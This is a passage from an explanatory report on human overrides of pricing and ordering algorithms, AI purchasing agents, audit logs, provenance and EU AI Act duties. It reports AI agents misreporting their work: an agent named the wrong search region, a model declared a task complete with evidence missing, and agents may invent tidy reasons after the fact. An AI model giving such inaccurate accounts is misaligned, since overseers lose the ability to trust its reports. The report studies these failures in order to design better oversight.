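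Other companies' forecasters have often done less well. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones typically improved it, particularly when they were large. There was only weak evidence that the forecasters were using relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to react to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting demand.

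The distributor could require stronger evidence before anyone raises a sales forecast. This would not block the hose correction, which raises the order from 600 to 1,000 because the deliveries change, while expected sales stay at 1,000. The rule would apply to a buyer who raises the forecast to 1,300 because April "feels busy".

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found that better forecast performance need not bring better profit. Two forecasts that miss by the same amount can have very different costs. If the distributor orders 100 hoses too few, it loses £600, but if it orders 100 too many, it may only have to store them until May. A business should judge adjustments by their effect on profit where it can.

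### Predicting which overrides will pay off

Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion shops, tested whether it could tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. Its algorithm sets a discount of 0–70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can then lower the price further, but they choose a single discount for all countries. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices but about 15% of revenue.

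In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) predicted each product's profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. They then ran two experiments that blocked managers' price changes for a random selection of products. The pilot included only the lower-ranked half of the overrides, which limited what Zalando could lose if the managers were right. The main experiment blocked every override in the selected groups of products. The table shows how blocking affected products whose prices managers had tried to change.

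| | Pilot: lower-ranked half of overrides | Main experiment: all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 32,000 products in 12 countries | About 650,000 products in eight countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | Up 30% | Up about 14% |
| Revenue | Down 60% | Down 38% |
| Profit | Up 237% | No significant change |

The 237% is a large percentage of a small amount, because part of this group was losing money at the managers' prices. In the main experiment, the effects of the better and worse overrides roughly cancelled out. Blocking the higher-ranked half of overrides reduced profit, while blocking the lower-ranked half seemed to raise it, but not by a statistically significant amount. Across Zalando's whole range, blocking overrides had no significant effect on revenue or profit, since managers had changed only about 7% of the prices.

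The pilot lasted only two weeks, which could have made the managers look worse than they were. Managers often cut prices to clear stock that isn't selling, and the cost of blocking such a cut may appear only at the end of the season, when the shop is left with unsold clothes.

Another weakness of the ranking is that it relies on the company's own predictions, so an override based on a fact missing from the company's data will look like a mistake. The main experiment suggests that the ranking was still useful, but it can't show that the ranking was right about every override. A smaller business could use a similar ranking to question overrides instead of blocking them. If the buyer changes an order from 1,000 hoses to 1,400, software can compare the expected profit of both orders and ask what the buyer knows that would justify the extra 400. A good answer would be that the landscaping firm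 has ordered them.

People seem to add the most in unusual cases. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They modelled how each salesperson set prices, then showed salespeople the price from their own model while they prepared quotes. Profit on those quotes rose by 11%. The models had less information than the salespeople, but they applied each person's pricing policy consistently from day to day.

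The researchers also estimated what each quote would have earned at the model's price and at the salesperson's. The model did better on most quotes, but salespeople did better on complex or unusual ones. A second model could predict who would do better and assign each quote accordingly, and this combination would have earned significantly more than either alone. This result was calculated from past data, so it is weaker evidence than the 11% from the experiment, but it agrees with the spare-parts results, where merchants did best with products that had no history.

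### What the system learns next

Each decision also becomes part of the data for the next one. Suppose the agent recommends selling the connector at £20, the buyer overrides it with £18, and the distributor sells 140. If the sales record keeps only the recommended price, it will wrongly show that customers bought 140 connectors at £20. The software will then overestimate how many the distributor can sell at that price.

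*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (Miroshnichenko, 2026) describes software that suggests nightly prices for holiday flats. When someone overrides a suggested price, it is unclear whether the person or the program deserves the credit for a booking. The paper proposes that the software save both the recommended and the applied price, learn from the applied one and give overridden nights less weight. The data come from one property with two rooms, so the paper is more useful for its description of the problem than as evidence that the remedy works.

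The value of an override can change as an algorithm learns. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises research by Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen and two colleagues on managers who can overrule an algorithm's prices. Early overrides help the algorithm learn, perhaps by providing data on how customers react to prices it would not have tried. Later overrides are most valuable when they correct its errors. Managers and the algorithm together can do better than either alone, but only if the managers' judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to add useful information and isn't so biased that it distorts what the algorithm learns. A business with a new pricing tool therefore has reason to tolerate more experimental overrides at the start than a year later.

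Accepting a wrong recommendation can distort the data as well. If the buyer had approved 600 hoses, the distributor would have sold 600 in April and run out. The agent plans from the last three Aprils, so next year it might average 1,000, 1,000 and 600 and expect customers to want only 867, because the sales record would leave out the demand that the distributor couldn't meet. When a product runs out, someone should mark that month's sales figure as too low.

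Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar danger in training language models on people's reactions, as developers often do. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, the next model can learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which makes careful review even harder.

### From algorithms to AI agents

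The spare-parts, Zalando, demand-forecast and aluminium studies all involved forecasting, stock or pricing algorithms. The nearest evidence on language-model agents comes from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which 69 people in a classroom played a stock-ordering game based on real fashion products. A standard stock formula suggested an order in each round. An agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash could read the suggestion and the product description and choose a different quantity. The researchers measured profit as a share of the maximum a player would earn by meeting all demand and never having stock left over.

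| Who decided the orders | Profit, as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 37.6% |
| People, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 46.6% |
| The agent, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 48.2% |
| The agent, with written guidance from a person every four rounds | 46.4% |
| People, after seeing the agent's suggestion and reasons | 53.4% |

People with the final say did better than the agent alone and better than people who could only guide it. At first this seems to contradict the advice to correct inputs and leave the output to the system, since written guidance is a kind of input.

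The way people used the final say makes the conflict smaller. In one of the three games, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. Participants made up for this false delivery record by ordering more than the agent suggested, just as the buyer would by typing 1,000 over 600. The game gave them no way to correct the record itself. Those who guided the agent could mention a lost order, but only every fourth round. Baek and colleagues note that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap. Gemini 3 Flash is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

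Correcting the input is better than overriding the recommendation when the reviewer can do it quickly and confirm that the agent has used the correction. If the agent still proposes 600 after the buyer has removed the delivery, the buyer should order 1,000 and report the fault.

The agent in the game sometimes noticed lost shipments without help. In one test, the formula recommended ordering nothing because 936 units were listed as on their way. The agent worked out that several shipments were lost and only 390 units were still coming, so it ordered 210 more. It did not always notice such losses, which is why the participants' overrides helped. A person and an agent who both look for missing deliveries will miss fewer than either would alone, unless they miss the same ones.

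Other lessons apply less consistently to agents. People's habits, such as raising forecasts on thin evidence, should persist whatever software makes the recommendation. People's advantage with new products may shrink, because an agent can read supplier emails that the older algorithms could not use, though it will still miss what suppliers say in person. Zalando's way of ranking overrides needs a reliable prediction of profit, so a business that copies it should take that prediction from a tested forecasting program rather than from the agent.

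Agents also keep notes, which can outlast a correction. The agent in the game could write short memos to itself for later rounds. In one test, demand varied around 100 units a week. After one week of 145, the agent noted that demand had moved to a higher level and forecast 145–150 for the next week. Demand over the next five weeks was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63, but the agent kept revising its note instead of dropping it. If the purchasing agent has a note saying that 400 hoses will arrive on 12 April, the buyer has to delete the note as well as correct the list.

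## Recording what the agent changed and why

The buyer has corrected the list of incoming deliveries, rerun the agent and approved an order for 1,000 hoses. If nobody records how that happened, the purchasing system will show only an order for the usual quantity. Next spring nobody will be able to tell that the agent first proposed 600, why it did so or which other orders relied on the same list. The audit trail has to include enough detail for someone who wasn't there to work this out.

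### What an entry should contain

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a paper on the design of agent software, recommends logging every tool call with its parameters, the time, the request that prompted it and the reasoning that led to it. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) points out that a record that task B followed task A doesn't explain why the system chose B instead of C. At a minimum, the record must also give the model version, the input, the rule or threshold that determined the choice, and the choice itself.

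A business also needs to know who approved a change, what came of it and how to reverse it. That makes 11 fields. Here they are for the hose order, with one entry for the draft that the buyer refused and one for the order that replaced it:

| Field | Draft for 600 | Order for 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 March, 09:10 | 30 March, 10:05 | Software |
| Agent and model version | Purchasing agent 3.2, model version of 1 March | Same | Software |
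| Request and requester | Daily stock review, on the purchasing manager's schedule | Rerun, at the buyer's request | Software |
| Data read and its date | Stock count: 0 (30 March, 07:00). Sales for the last three Aprils. Incoming deliveries list: 400 hoses due 12 April (30 March, 02:00) | Same stock count and sales. Incoming deliveries list after the buyer's correction: no hoses (30 March, 10:00) | Software |
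| Rule or authority | Purchasing policy, version 4: the agent may draft orders and a buyer must approve them | Same | Software |
| Tool call | Create draft order: hose, 600 | Change draft order: hose, 1,000 | Software |
| Value before and after | No order; draft for 600 | Draft for 600; draft for 1,000 | Software |
| Stated reason | Expected sales of 1,000, none in stock, 400 on the way | Expected sales of 1,000, none in stock, none on the way | Agent |
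| Approver | Buyer refused at 09:50, because the delivery record shows that the supplier cancelled all 400 hoses on 28 March | Buyer approved at 10:10 | Buyer |
| Outcome | No order sent | Supplier confirmed 1,000 hoses at 11:20 | Supplier's reply |
| How to undo it | Delete the draft | Change the order free of charge until 11:20 on 31 March, then negotiate with the supplier | Software |

The second entry leaves the first in place. A good audit trail is append-only, meaning software can add entries but can't change old ones, so a reader sees both the mistake and the correction. The buyer's correction of the list needs its own entry, with the old value (400), the new value (none) and the delivery record as evidence.

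The entry should give the name of the nightly list as well as its date, because a recent date doesn't show that the list was right. With the name, an investigator knows to compare the list with the original delivery record.

Yu's design writes one log entry before an action and another when the action finishes or fails. If the connection fails while the agent is sending the order, the log will show an action that started and never finished. Staff then know to ask the supplier whether it received the order before letting the agent send it again.

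The agent also needs its own account. If it signs in as the buyer, its changes will look like the buyer's work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list traceable identity and auditability as separate principles for managing the risks of agents. A business needs both, because even a complete log will lead an investigator to the wrong person if it records the wrong name.

### What the software observed and what the agent reported

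The last column of the table shows the source of each piece of information. Only the stated reason came from the agent. The software should fill in fields such as the data read and the tool call automatically, because an agent's own account of its actions can be wrong.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent they were running at Oracle's cloud business. The agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but the request it had sent to its tool specified Ashburn, a different region. The logged request showed the mistake without anyone having to work out what the agent was "thinking". The paper doesn't give the date or consequences of the mistake, or how often such mismatches occurred.

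To catch such mismatches, Vispute and Kadam propose three logs that the agent doesn't write. One copies every request to a tool and every reply, another records the commands the agent runs on its computer, and the third records each file that appears, changes or disappears. After the work ends, a separate program compares these logs with the agent's account. It looks for actions the agent left out or made up, and actions for which the agent named the wrong tool or input, then gives the account a score between 0 and 1.

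The distributor can start with a simpler check. Its purchasing system can already log the requests it receives, and staff can compare the agent's summaries with that log.

### Decision, execution and change provenance

Provenance is the set of recorded links from a decision back to the data, rules and approvals it rested on. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, separates three kinds:

- Decision provenance links a decision to the rules and facts that governed it, and leaves out records that the agent merely came across.
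- Execution provenance links a task to evidence of its completion that doesn't depend on the agent's word.
- Change provenance links a rule or fact to all the later work that relied on it, so that people know what to redo when it changes.

A reviewer can check the provenance of an agent's decision by comparing the records the agent cites as governing it with the records that should govern it. The citation is sound if every cited record should govern the decision. If the decision needs all the records that should govern it, the citation is complete only if it also includes them all.

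For the hose order, *G* contains the stock count, the sales history and the delivery record. The agent cited the first two and the nightly list. Its citation was unsound because the list is only a copy, and incomplete because it left out the delivery record. If the supplier had not cancelled, 600 would have been the right order, but the citation would have been just as faulty. A correct result can therefore hide a weakness that causes an error the next time.

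Salas built a system called MATRIX to record all three kinds. A language model reads the documents and proposes actions. Ordinary software records which rules and facts each decision relied on, and refuses to close a task until the required evidence exists. Salas tested MATRIX with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and compared it with more direct uses of the same model:

| Test | Without MATRIX | With MATRIX |
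|---|---|---|
| Chose the expected action | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Cited a record that did not govern the decision | 6 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |
| Closed a task although evidence was missing | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Steps repeated after a policy changed | 18 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the model looked up company policies before deciding what to do. Both methods always chose the expected action, so a test of results alone would have shown no difference. But the 15 runs were three repeats of five scenarios, and the six faulty citations came from two of those scenarios. MATRIX also needed 36 calls to the model instead of 30. A version that ran its extra check on every decision, rather than only when the model asked for one, cited an irrelevant exception in two runs.

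The third row shows why an agent's report that a task is done doesn't prove it. The agent had to complete six steps to take on a new supplier, and one step, a data processing agreement, lacked the evidence that the rules required. The model had already reviewed its plan against a checklist, and the plan was correct, but reviewing a plan can't show whether anyone has carried it out. Without MATRIX, the model declared the whole task complete in every run.

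MATRIX kept the unfinished step open. In a follow-up test, it also identified the missing evidence, closed the task only after checking the agent's second attempt, and kept the failed attempt on record. The hose order should be closed when the supplier's confirmation lists the right hose, 1,000 units and a delivery date, not when the agent reports "order placed".

In the last row, a new version of a privacy policy changed what one of the six steps required. Both methods brought the work up to date, but the one without links between the policy and the steps had to repeat all six steps to be safe in each of three runs, while MATRIX repeated only the affected one. Salas told both systems about the new policy, so the test doesn't show whether either would have detected the change.

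Salas wrote a rule that stopped the model from deciding a case if a required type of policy was missing. In the first trials, the rule stopped all 12 incomplete cases, none of which the model had referred to a person, and let all 120 complete ones through. Salas then tried the approach on 30 new cases, which AI agents had prepared and reviewed without seeing the rule. It stopped all 23 incomplete cases but also all seven complete ones. Even after a repair, it let through only three of 20 complete cases in a larger set.

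The software had applied the rule as written, but the rule didn't fit cases that someone else had prepared. The distributor could make the same mistake by requiring a confirmed arrival date for every incoming delivery. That rule would have caught the hose error, but it would also stop most good orders if suppliers rarely confirm dates. Before switching it on, the distributor should run the rule on past orders and count how many good ones it blocks.

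Salas's scenarios were all small and invented, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how much it would help a real business. MATRIX also can't detect when the model has chosen the wrong record. If the model had treated the nightly list as the authority on deliveries, MATRIX would have preserved that mistake.

### When a log of every step leaves out the reason

A log can record every action an agent takes without showing why it took them. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that investigates database faults. In two runs, the agent tests the program that accepts connections to the database. It does so in the first run because it is checking every layer of the system in order, and in the second because it has recognised a code in the error message. The two logs are identical, but in the second run the agent might never have done the test if the message had been worded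 differently.

The model's replies may include a reason, but the wording changes from run to run and some replies give none. Vispute and Kadam therefore propose an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent fills in three extra fields at each step:

| Field | What it holds | Hose order |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Why the agent took the step | Find out how many hoses are already coming |
| Observation | What it concluded from the reply | 400 hoses will arrive on 12 April |
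| Inference | How that changes what it does next | Subtract 400 from the order |

An ordinary log would show that the agent opened the list and later drafted an order for 600. The observation field shows that the agent went wrong by treating the list's estimated date as a definite arrival date.

The proposed record also includes each version of the agent's plan, the event that made it change the plan, the evidence for its final answer and the explanations it rejected. If these fields are filled in the same way every time, a business can analyze hundreds of decisions at once. For example, the distributor could find out how often the agent relied on a delivery without a confirmed date and how many of those orders turned out wrong.

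The agent writes these fields itself, and its stated reasons may not be the real ones. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may invent a tidy story afterwards or fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases. They reply that doctors' notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported and are still useful for reviewing decisions. The comparison is limited, because a hospital can question a doctor about an old note, but the supplier may have withdrawn the model that wrote an agent's reasons.

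Investigators can check some of the agent's stated reasons against the independent logs. If the agent said it wanted to confirm that a delivery was still coming, the log should contain a request for the delivery record. Vispute and Kadam's paper describes a plan to test the proposal but reports no results, so nobody yet knows whether the extra fields lead to better investigations.

### Investigating a past change

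Suppose the buyer had approved 600 hoses after all, and they had sold out on 18 April. A finance manager who wants to know why could follow six steps:

1. Find the altered value. The manager searches the log for the entries that set the order quantity to 600. If several entries changed it, the manager reads them in order, because a later change may have replaced a correct number.
2. Find the action and who took it. The tool call shows that the agent drafted the order, and the approval shows that the buyer accepted it.
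3. Check the inputs and the authority as they stood at the time. The agent counted 400 incoming hoses, but the history of the delivery record shows that the supplier had cancelled them two days before. The purchasing policy allowed the agent to draft orders, so it stayed within its authority.
4. Rerun the decision with one input changed. The manager gives the agent the saved inputs again, with no incoming hoses instead of 400. If it now proposes 1,000, the cancelled delivery accounts for the whole difference.
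5. List the later decisions that relied on the same input. A search of the "data read" field for the nightly list finds the other orders that used it, such as the sprinkler order, and any notes that the agent made from it. The manager also has to ask staff about decisions outside the system, such as a promise to a customer that hoses would be back on 12 April.
6. Undo what is still worth undoing. The missed hose sales are gone, but there may be time to add 50 sprinklers to the order, delete the agent's note and write to the customer.

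The third step depends on dates. If the supplier had cancelled on 2 April, ordering 600 on 30 March would have been reasonable. The manager would then need to find out why nobody reacted to the cancellation, and changing how the agent orders would not help.

Change provenance saves time in the fifth step. Suppose 80 of the agent's orders are still open, and the agent subtracted an incoming delivery when it calculated eight of them. At half an hour each, rechecking all 80 would take 40 hours, while rechecking the eight would take four. The distributor can find those eight only if each entry records which data the agent read.

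Restoring an old value can cause a new error. Suppose the agent cut the price of a hose connector from £20 to £18 on Monday, and the buyer set it to £19 on Wednesday. Restoring £20 on Friday would erase the buyer's decision. Software should restore the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent set. Otherwise, a person should decide. The reversal gets its own entry in the log.

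Changes are harder to track and undo when an agent keeps notes between tasks. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. They call rollback, the ability to return to an earlier state, the rarest capability. They also warn that an old summary can override newer evidence because the agent retrieves the summary more readily. After undoing a change, the manager should therefore ask the agent for a fresh recommendation and check that the old fact has not come back.

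### Where reruns fail

The fourth step assumes that the agent will give the same answer to the same inputs, but it may not. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Alnasir lists many things that an exact rerun of an AI system can depend on, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), how software prepares its inputs, the random seeds and the hardware. A distributor that rents its agent controls few of these, and the supplier may have replaced the model since March.

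The business data will have changed too. If the manager reruns the agent in May on live systems, it will read May's stock and May's deliveries, so a new answer would show nothing about the order in March. Vispute and Kadam separate three ways to revisit a decision:

- Narration goes through the saved record step by step without running anything.
- Mock replay runs a model again but gives it the saved replies from its tools.
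- Live replay carries out the original plan on the current systems.

Mock replay suits the fourth step because the manager can change one saved reply and keep the others. It fails if the agent makes a request it did not make in March, because there is no saved reply to that request.

Rerunning each version once is not enough, because the agent's answer can vary by chance. Suppose the delivery has no effect on the answer, and the agent proposes 600 in 80% of runs and 1,000 in the other 20%. If the manager runs it once with the delivery and once without, the two answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the manager might wrongly attribute the difference to the delivery.

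Five runs of each version give a much clearer answer. If the agent proposes 600 in all five runs with the delivery and 1,000 in all five without it, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the probability of that pattern would be 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about one in 9,500. However, the test shows only how the agent behaves now. If its model has changed since March, the saved inputs and tool calls are better evidence of what happened then.

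### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules on logs, human oversight and explanations, most of which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main high-risk areas, which include recruitment and managing workers, credit checks, the pricing of life and health insurance, and education. Ordering hoses is not among them, so the Act doesn't require the distributor to keep the entries above. An agent that ranked job applicants for the distributor would probably be high-risk.

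These are the main duties for the uses on that list:

| Duty | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system must be able to record events automatically. Its provider and the business that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The provider must design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. The business must assign trained people with the authority to do so | 2 December 2027 |
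| Explanation (Article 86) | The business must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to a person whom the decision seriously affects, if that person asks | 2 August 2026, with a complication |

The first two dates are new. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500 notes that the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, so a business shouldn't plan on another delay.

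The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the right exists only for decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. A lender or employer would be wise to prepare its explanations now and take legal advice on the date.

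Putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't remove these duties. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to stop classifying them as high-risk. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* says the duty to explain also covers decisions that a person made using an AI system's output, and that it falls on the business that used the system, not on the provider.

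Systems can be exempt if they do only narrow or preparatory work, such as a limited procedural task that doesn't materially influence the decision. The provider assesses this itself and has to document the assessment. According to Legal 500, the exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The Commission had not adopted its final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

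Systems in use before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent may not stay exempt for long, because suppliers update agents often and one update could count as a significant change.

US credit law is an older and more specific example of a duty to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary also requires the lender to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant wouldn't see how they relate to repaying a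 loan.

A lender shouldn't simply copy an agent's explanation into a refusal letter. If the agent writes that the applicant's income was too low when the real reason was a short employment history, the letter will give a plausible but false reason. To avoid this, the lender could make the decision with a scoring formula whose factors it can list, and use the agent only to collect the documents. If the agent does influence the decision, the lender needs to record the inputs and should test whether changing the stated factor changes the result.

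### Privacy, retention and tampering

A log that copies everything an agent reads will soon contain customers' addresses, complaints and payment details. The distributor can keep much of this information out of the log by recording a customer number and leaving the personal details in the customer database, where access rules already apply. The entry for the hose order needs no personal data except the names or staff numbers of the people who requested and approved the order.

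Ding and colleagues point out that information can survive in summaries and other copies after someone deletes the original. If a customer asks the distributor to erase their personal data, staff therefore have to check the agent's notes and saved tool replies as well as the customer's record. The "data read" field also helps with this, because it shows which entries used that record.

How long to keep a record depends on how long the effects of the recorded action last. By default, the software that Vispute and Kadam describe keeps records for 14 days and holds at most 50, although users can mark individual records to keep. With one record per order and 40 orders a day, it would reach that maximum in little more than a day. The 14-day limit would also be too short, because it would delete the record of the 30 March hose order on 13 April, five days before the hoses sold out.

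The agent plans from the last three Aprils, so a mistake this April could affect its orders for three years. The distributor has good reason to keep the entries at least that long. They need little storage. Vispute and Kadam estimate that a record of ten steps takes up 25–130 kilobytes. Even at the top of that range, records for 40 orders a day would take up only about 1.9 gigabytes a year.

An audit trail is also weak evidence if the agent can edit it. In Vispute and Kadam's design, the independent logs go into a folder that the agent can read but not change, and the system copies them to another part of the computer that the agent doesn't control. Staff should face the same limits, so that a buyer who approved a bad order can't alter the entry that shows it.

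Software can also make later changes easy to detect by chaining the entries together. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if even one character of the text changes. The code for entry *i* is

*hᵢ* = *H*(*entryᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

where *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the code of the entry before. If someone later changes "400 hoses" to "300 hoses" in entry 12, its code no longer matches the one stored with it, and recalculating that code breaks the link to entry 13.

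Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every code from entry 12 onwards. The distributor can guard against this by sending the latest code each day to someone outside the purchasing department, such as its accountant. A rewritten log would then produce a code that differs from the accountant's copy.

A chain makes it harder to delete personal data, because removing a customer's name from an old entry would break the chain just as tampering does. This is another reason to store only the customer number, so that staff can delete the customer's details from the database without changing the entry or its code.

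## Training staff to question an agent

The audit trail of the hose order is also good training material, because a new buyer can use it to work through the same decision without risking £2,400. With a few dozen such entries, the distributor can build a training programme in five steps:

1. Show staff where this agent fails, with examples from its own record.
2. Let them practise on past orders with known outcomes.
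3. Include surprising recommendations that were right.
4. Give them feedback on results, next to a figure they can compare it with.
5. Test them during normal work with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real recommendations.

Researchers have tested several parts of this programme but not the whole. Most tests used simulated AI or older programs instead of agents, and some of the training didn't work.

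### Where this agent fails

The cheapest training is a sentence telling staff that AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such sentences in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing a disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI system labelled 60 samples for them. It was always wrong about one kind of sample, in which the colours were split 60 to 40, and right about all the others. Participants then classified 25 more samples without it.

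In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows roughly how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| | With the AI's advice | Afterwards, without it |
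|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: read "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: read "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: read neither | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI's advice | 4% | 6% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments, although the first had only 175 participants and its "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either of the other two groups. The third experiment repeated the second, but the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Warned participants made about eight times as many errors as people who worked alone.

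The evidence that the warning still protected people afterwards is weak. Vicente and Matute conclude that it did, because warned participants did about as well as those who had never had the AI's advice, while unwarned participants did significantly worse. But the warned and unwarned groups did not then differ significantly from each other.

Knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't tell people which of its recommendations to doubt. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who had the AI's advice reported noticing errors, and they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the group that read neither figure estimated the error rate most accurately but also followed the wrong advice most often.

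A buyer needs a specific warning, such as "The nightly list doesn't show cancellations, so open the delivery record before accepting any order the agent has reduced because a delivery is due." *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a paper on coding agents, proposes giving users an "agent profile" that lists an agent's tested strengths and weaknesses. The distributor's profile might note that the agent restocks familiar products reliably but treats estimated delivery dates as definite and underestimates demand for products that ran out last year.

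No profile will be complete. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. Each error that a check or complaint uncovers should be added to the profile. Even when nothing on the list applies, a buyer still has to check the claim that matters most.

### Practice on past orders

Training can teach people when to rely on an AI system, but it doesn't always help. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested a short training session with two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in photographs. People alone and the AI system alone were each right about 79% of the time, and people who used the system without training did slightly worse, at 77.2%. Training raised accuracy by 5.4%.

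The second task used multiple-choice exam questions, on which the AI system was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people. Participants who used the system got about 75% right, whether or not they had been trained. The researchers suggest that training made little difference because the system was so much more accurate than people and already gave explanations. If so, training should help most where staff and the agent are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

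Training can also make people trust an AI system too little. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first judged each review themselves. They then saw the verdict of an AI system that was right 80% of the time, with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and could change their answer.

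Three of the four groups spent eight reviews "debugging" the system between two batches of ten reviews. They corrected its highlights, decided whether its verdict was right and immediately learned the answer. The researchers expected this to teach people when to trust the system, but participants' estimates of its accuracy did not improve, and their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When the system's verdict differed from theirs, they changed their answer 28% of the time, down from 34%, although the system was usually more accurate than they were.

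The group that saw the system's mistakes first had the largest drop, from 39% to 29%. The Delft researchers suspect that a bad first impression made people rely on the system too little. However, the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the one that did no debugging, so tiredness may explain part of the decline.

The choice of examples may also have contributed. The system was wrong in half of the debugging reviews but in only a fifth of the others, so the training may have taught participants that it was right only half the time. The distributor has the same problem. If its agent is wrong 5% of the time, a realistic set of 20 practice orders would contain only one error, which is too few to learn from. The set needs a higher error rate than real work, so the trainer should state the real rate and start with a few orders that the agent got right.

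A set of 20 could contain five orders of each of these kinds:

| | Agent wrong | Agent right |
|---|---|---|
| Looks surprising | 600 hoses, because 400 are due from a delivery that the supplier has cancelled | 600 hoses, because 400 are on a lorry |
| Looks normal | 150 sprinklers, because 50 are due from a cancelled delivery | 1,000 hoses, because none are on the way |

The two orders for 600 look identical until the trainee opens the delivery record. A trainee who has learned only that "600 is too low" will get the second one wrong. Trainees need cases like the second because people readily reject good advice that surprises them, as most players in the kitchen game did. During practice they can also try such advice more than once, since a bad result does no harm.

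The trainer should mark each answer by what the records showed on the day the agent made its recommendation. Otherwise trainees learn to blame the agent for bad luck, such as a supplier cancelling a delivery after the order.

### Feedback on results

Staff get the answer to a practice case immediately, but it may take weeks to know whether a real order turned out well, and staff often never find out. Showing them the results can change what they do, as the fashion chain Zara found, but only if they understand the results.

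Zara's program for recommending clearance prices raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored it when Zara introduced it more widely. In the winter 2010 sales, managers accepted 61% of its prices in countries where Zara owned the shops, compared with 46% at franchises, which other companies ran.

In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) traced many of these overrides to managers' old habit of cutting a price whenever the stock seemed unlikely to sell out before the sale ended. The program aimed for the highest revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold, so it often recommended keeping a price that the manager then cut.

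Zara tried two changes to the program's screen. In 2011 it began showing managers their clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price, which had no significant effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' acceptance of the program's recommendations then rose by 9.4–9.6 percentage points relative to managers in Zara's own shops. A figure of 43 is hard to judge by itself, but a manager whose figure was 38 a year earlier can see that it has improved.

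The effect depended on how often franchise managers had accepted the program's prices before the second change:

| Earlier acceptance | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
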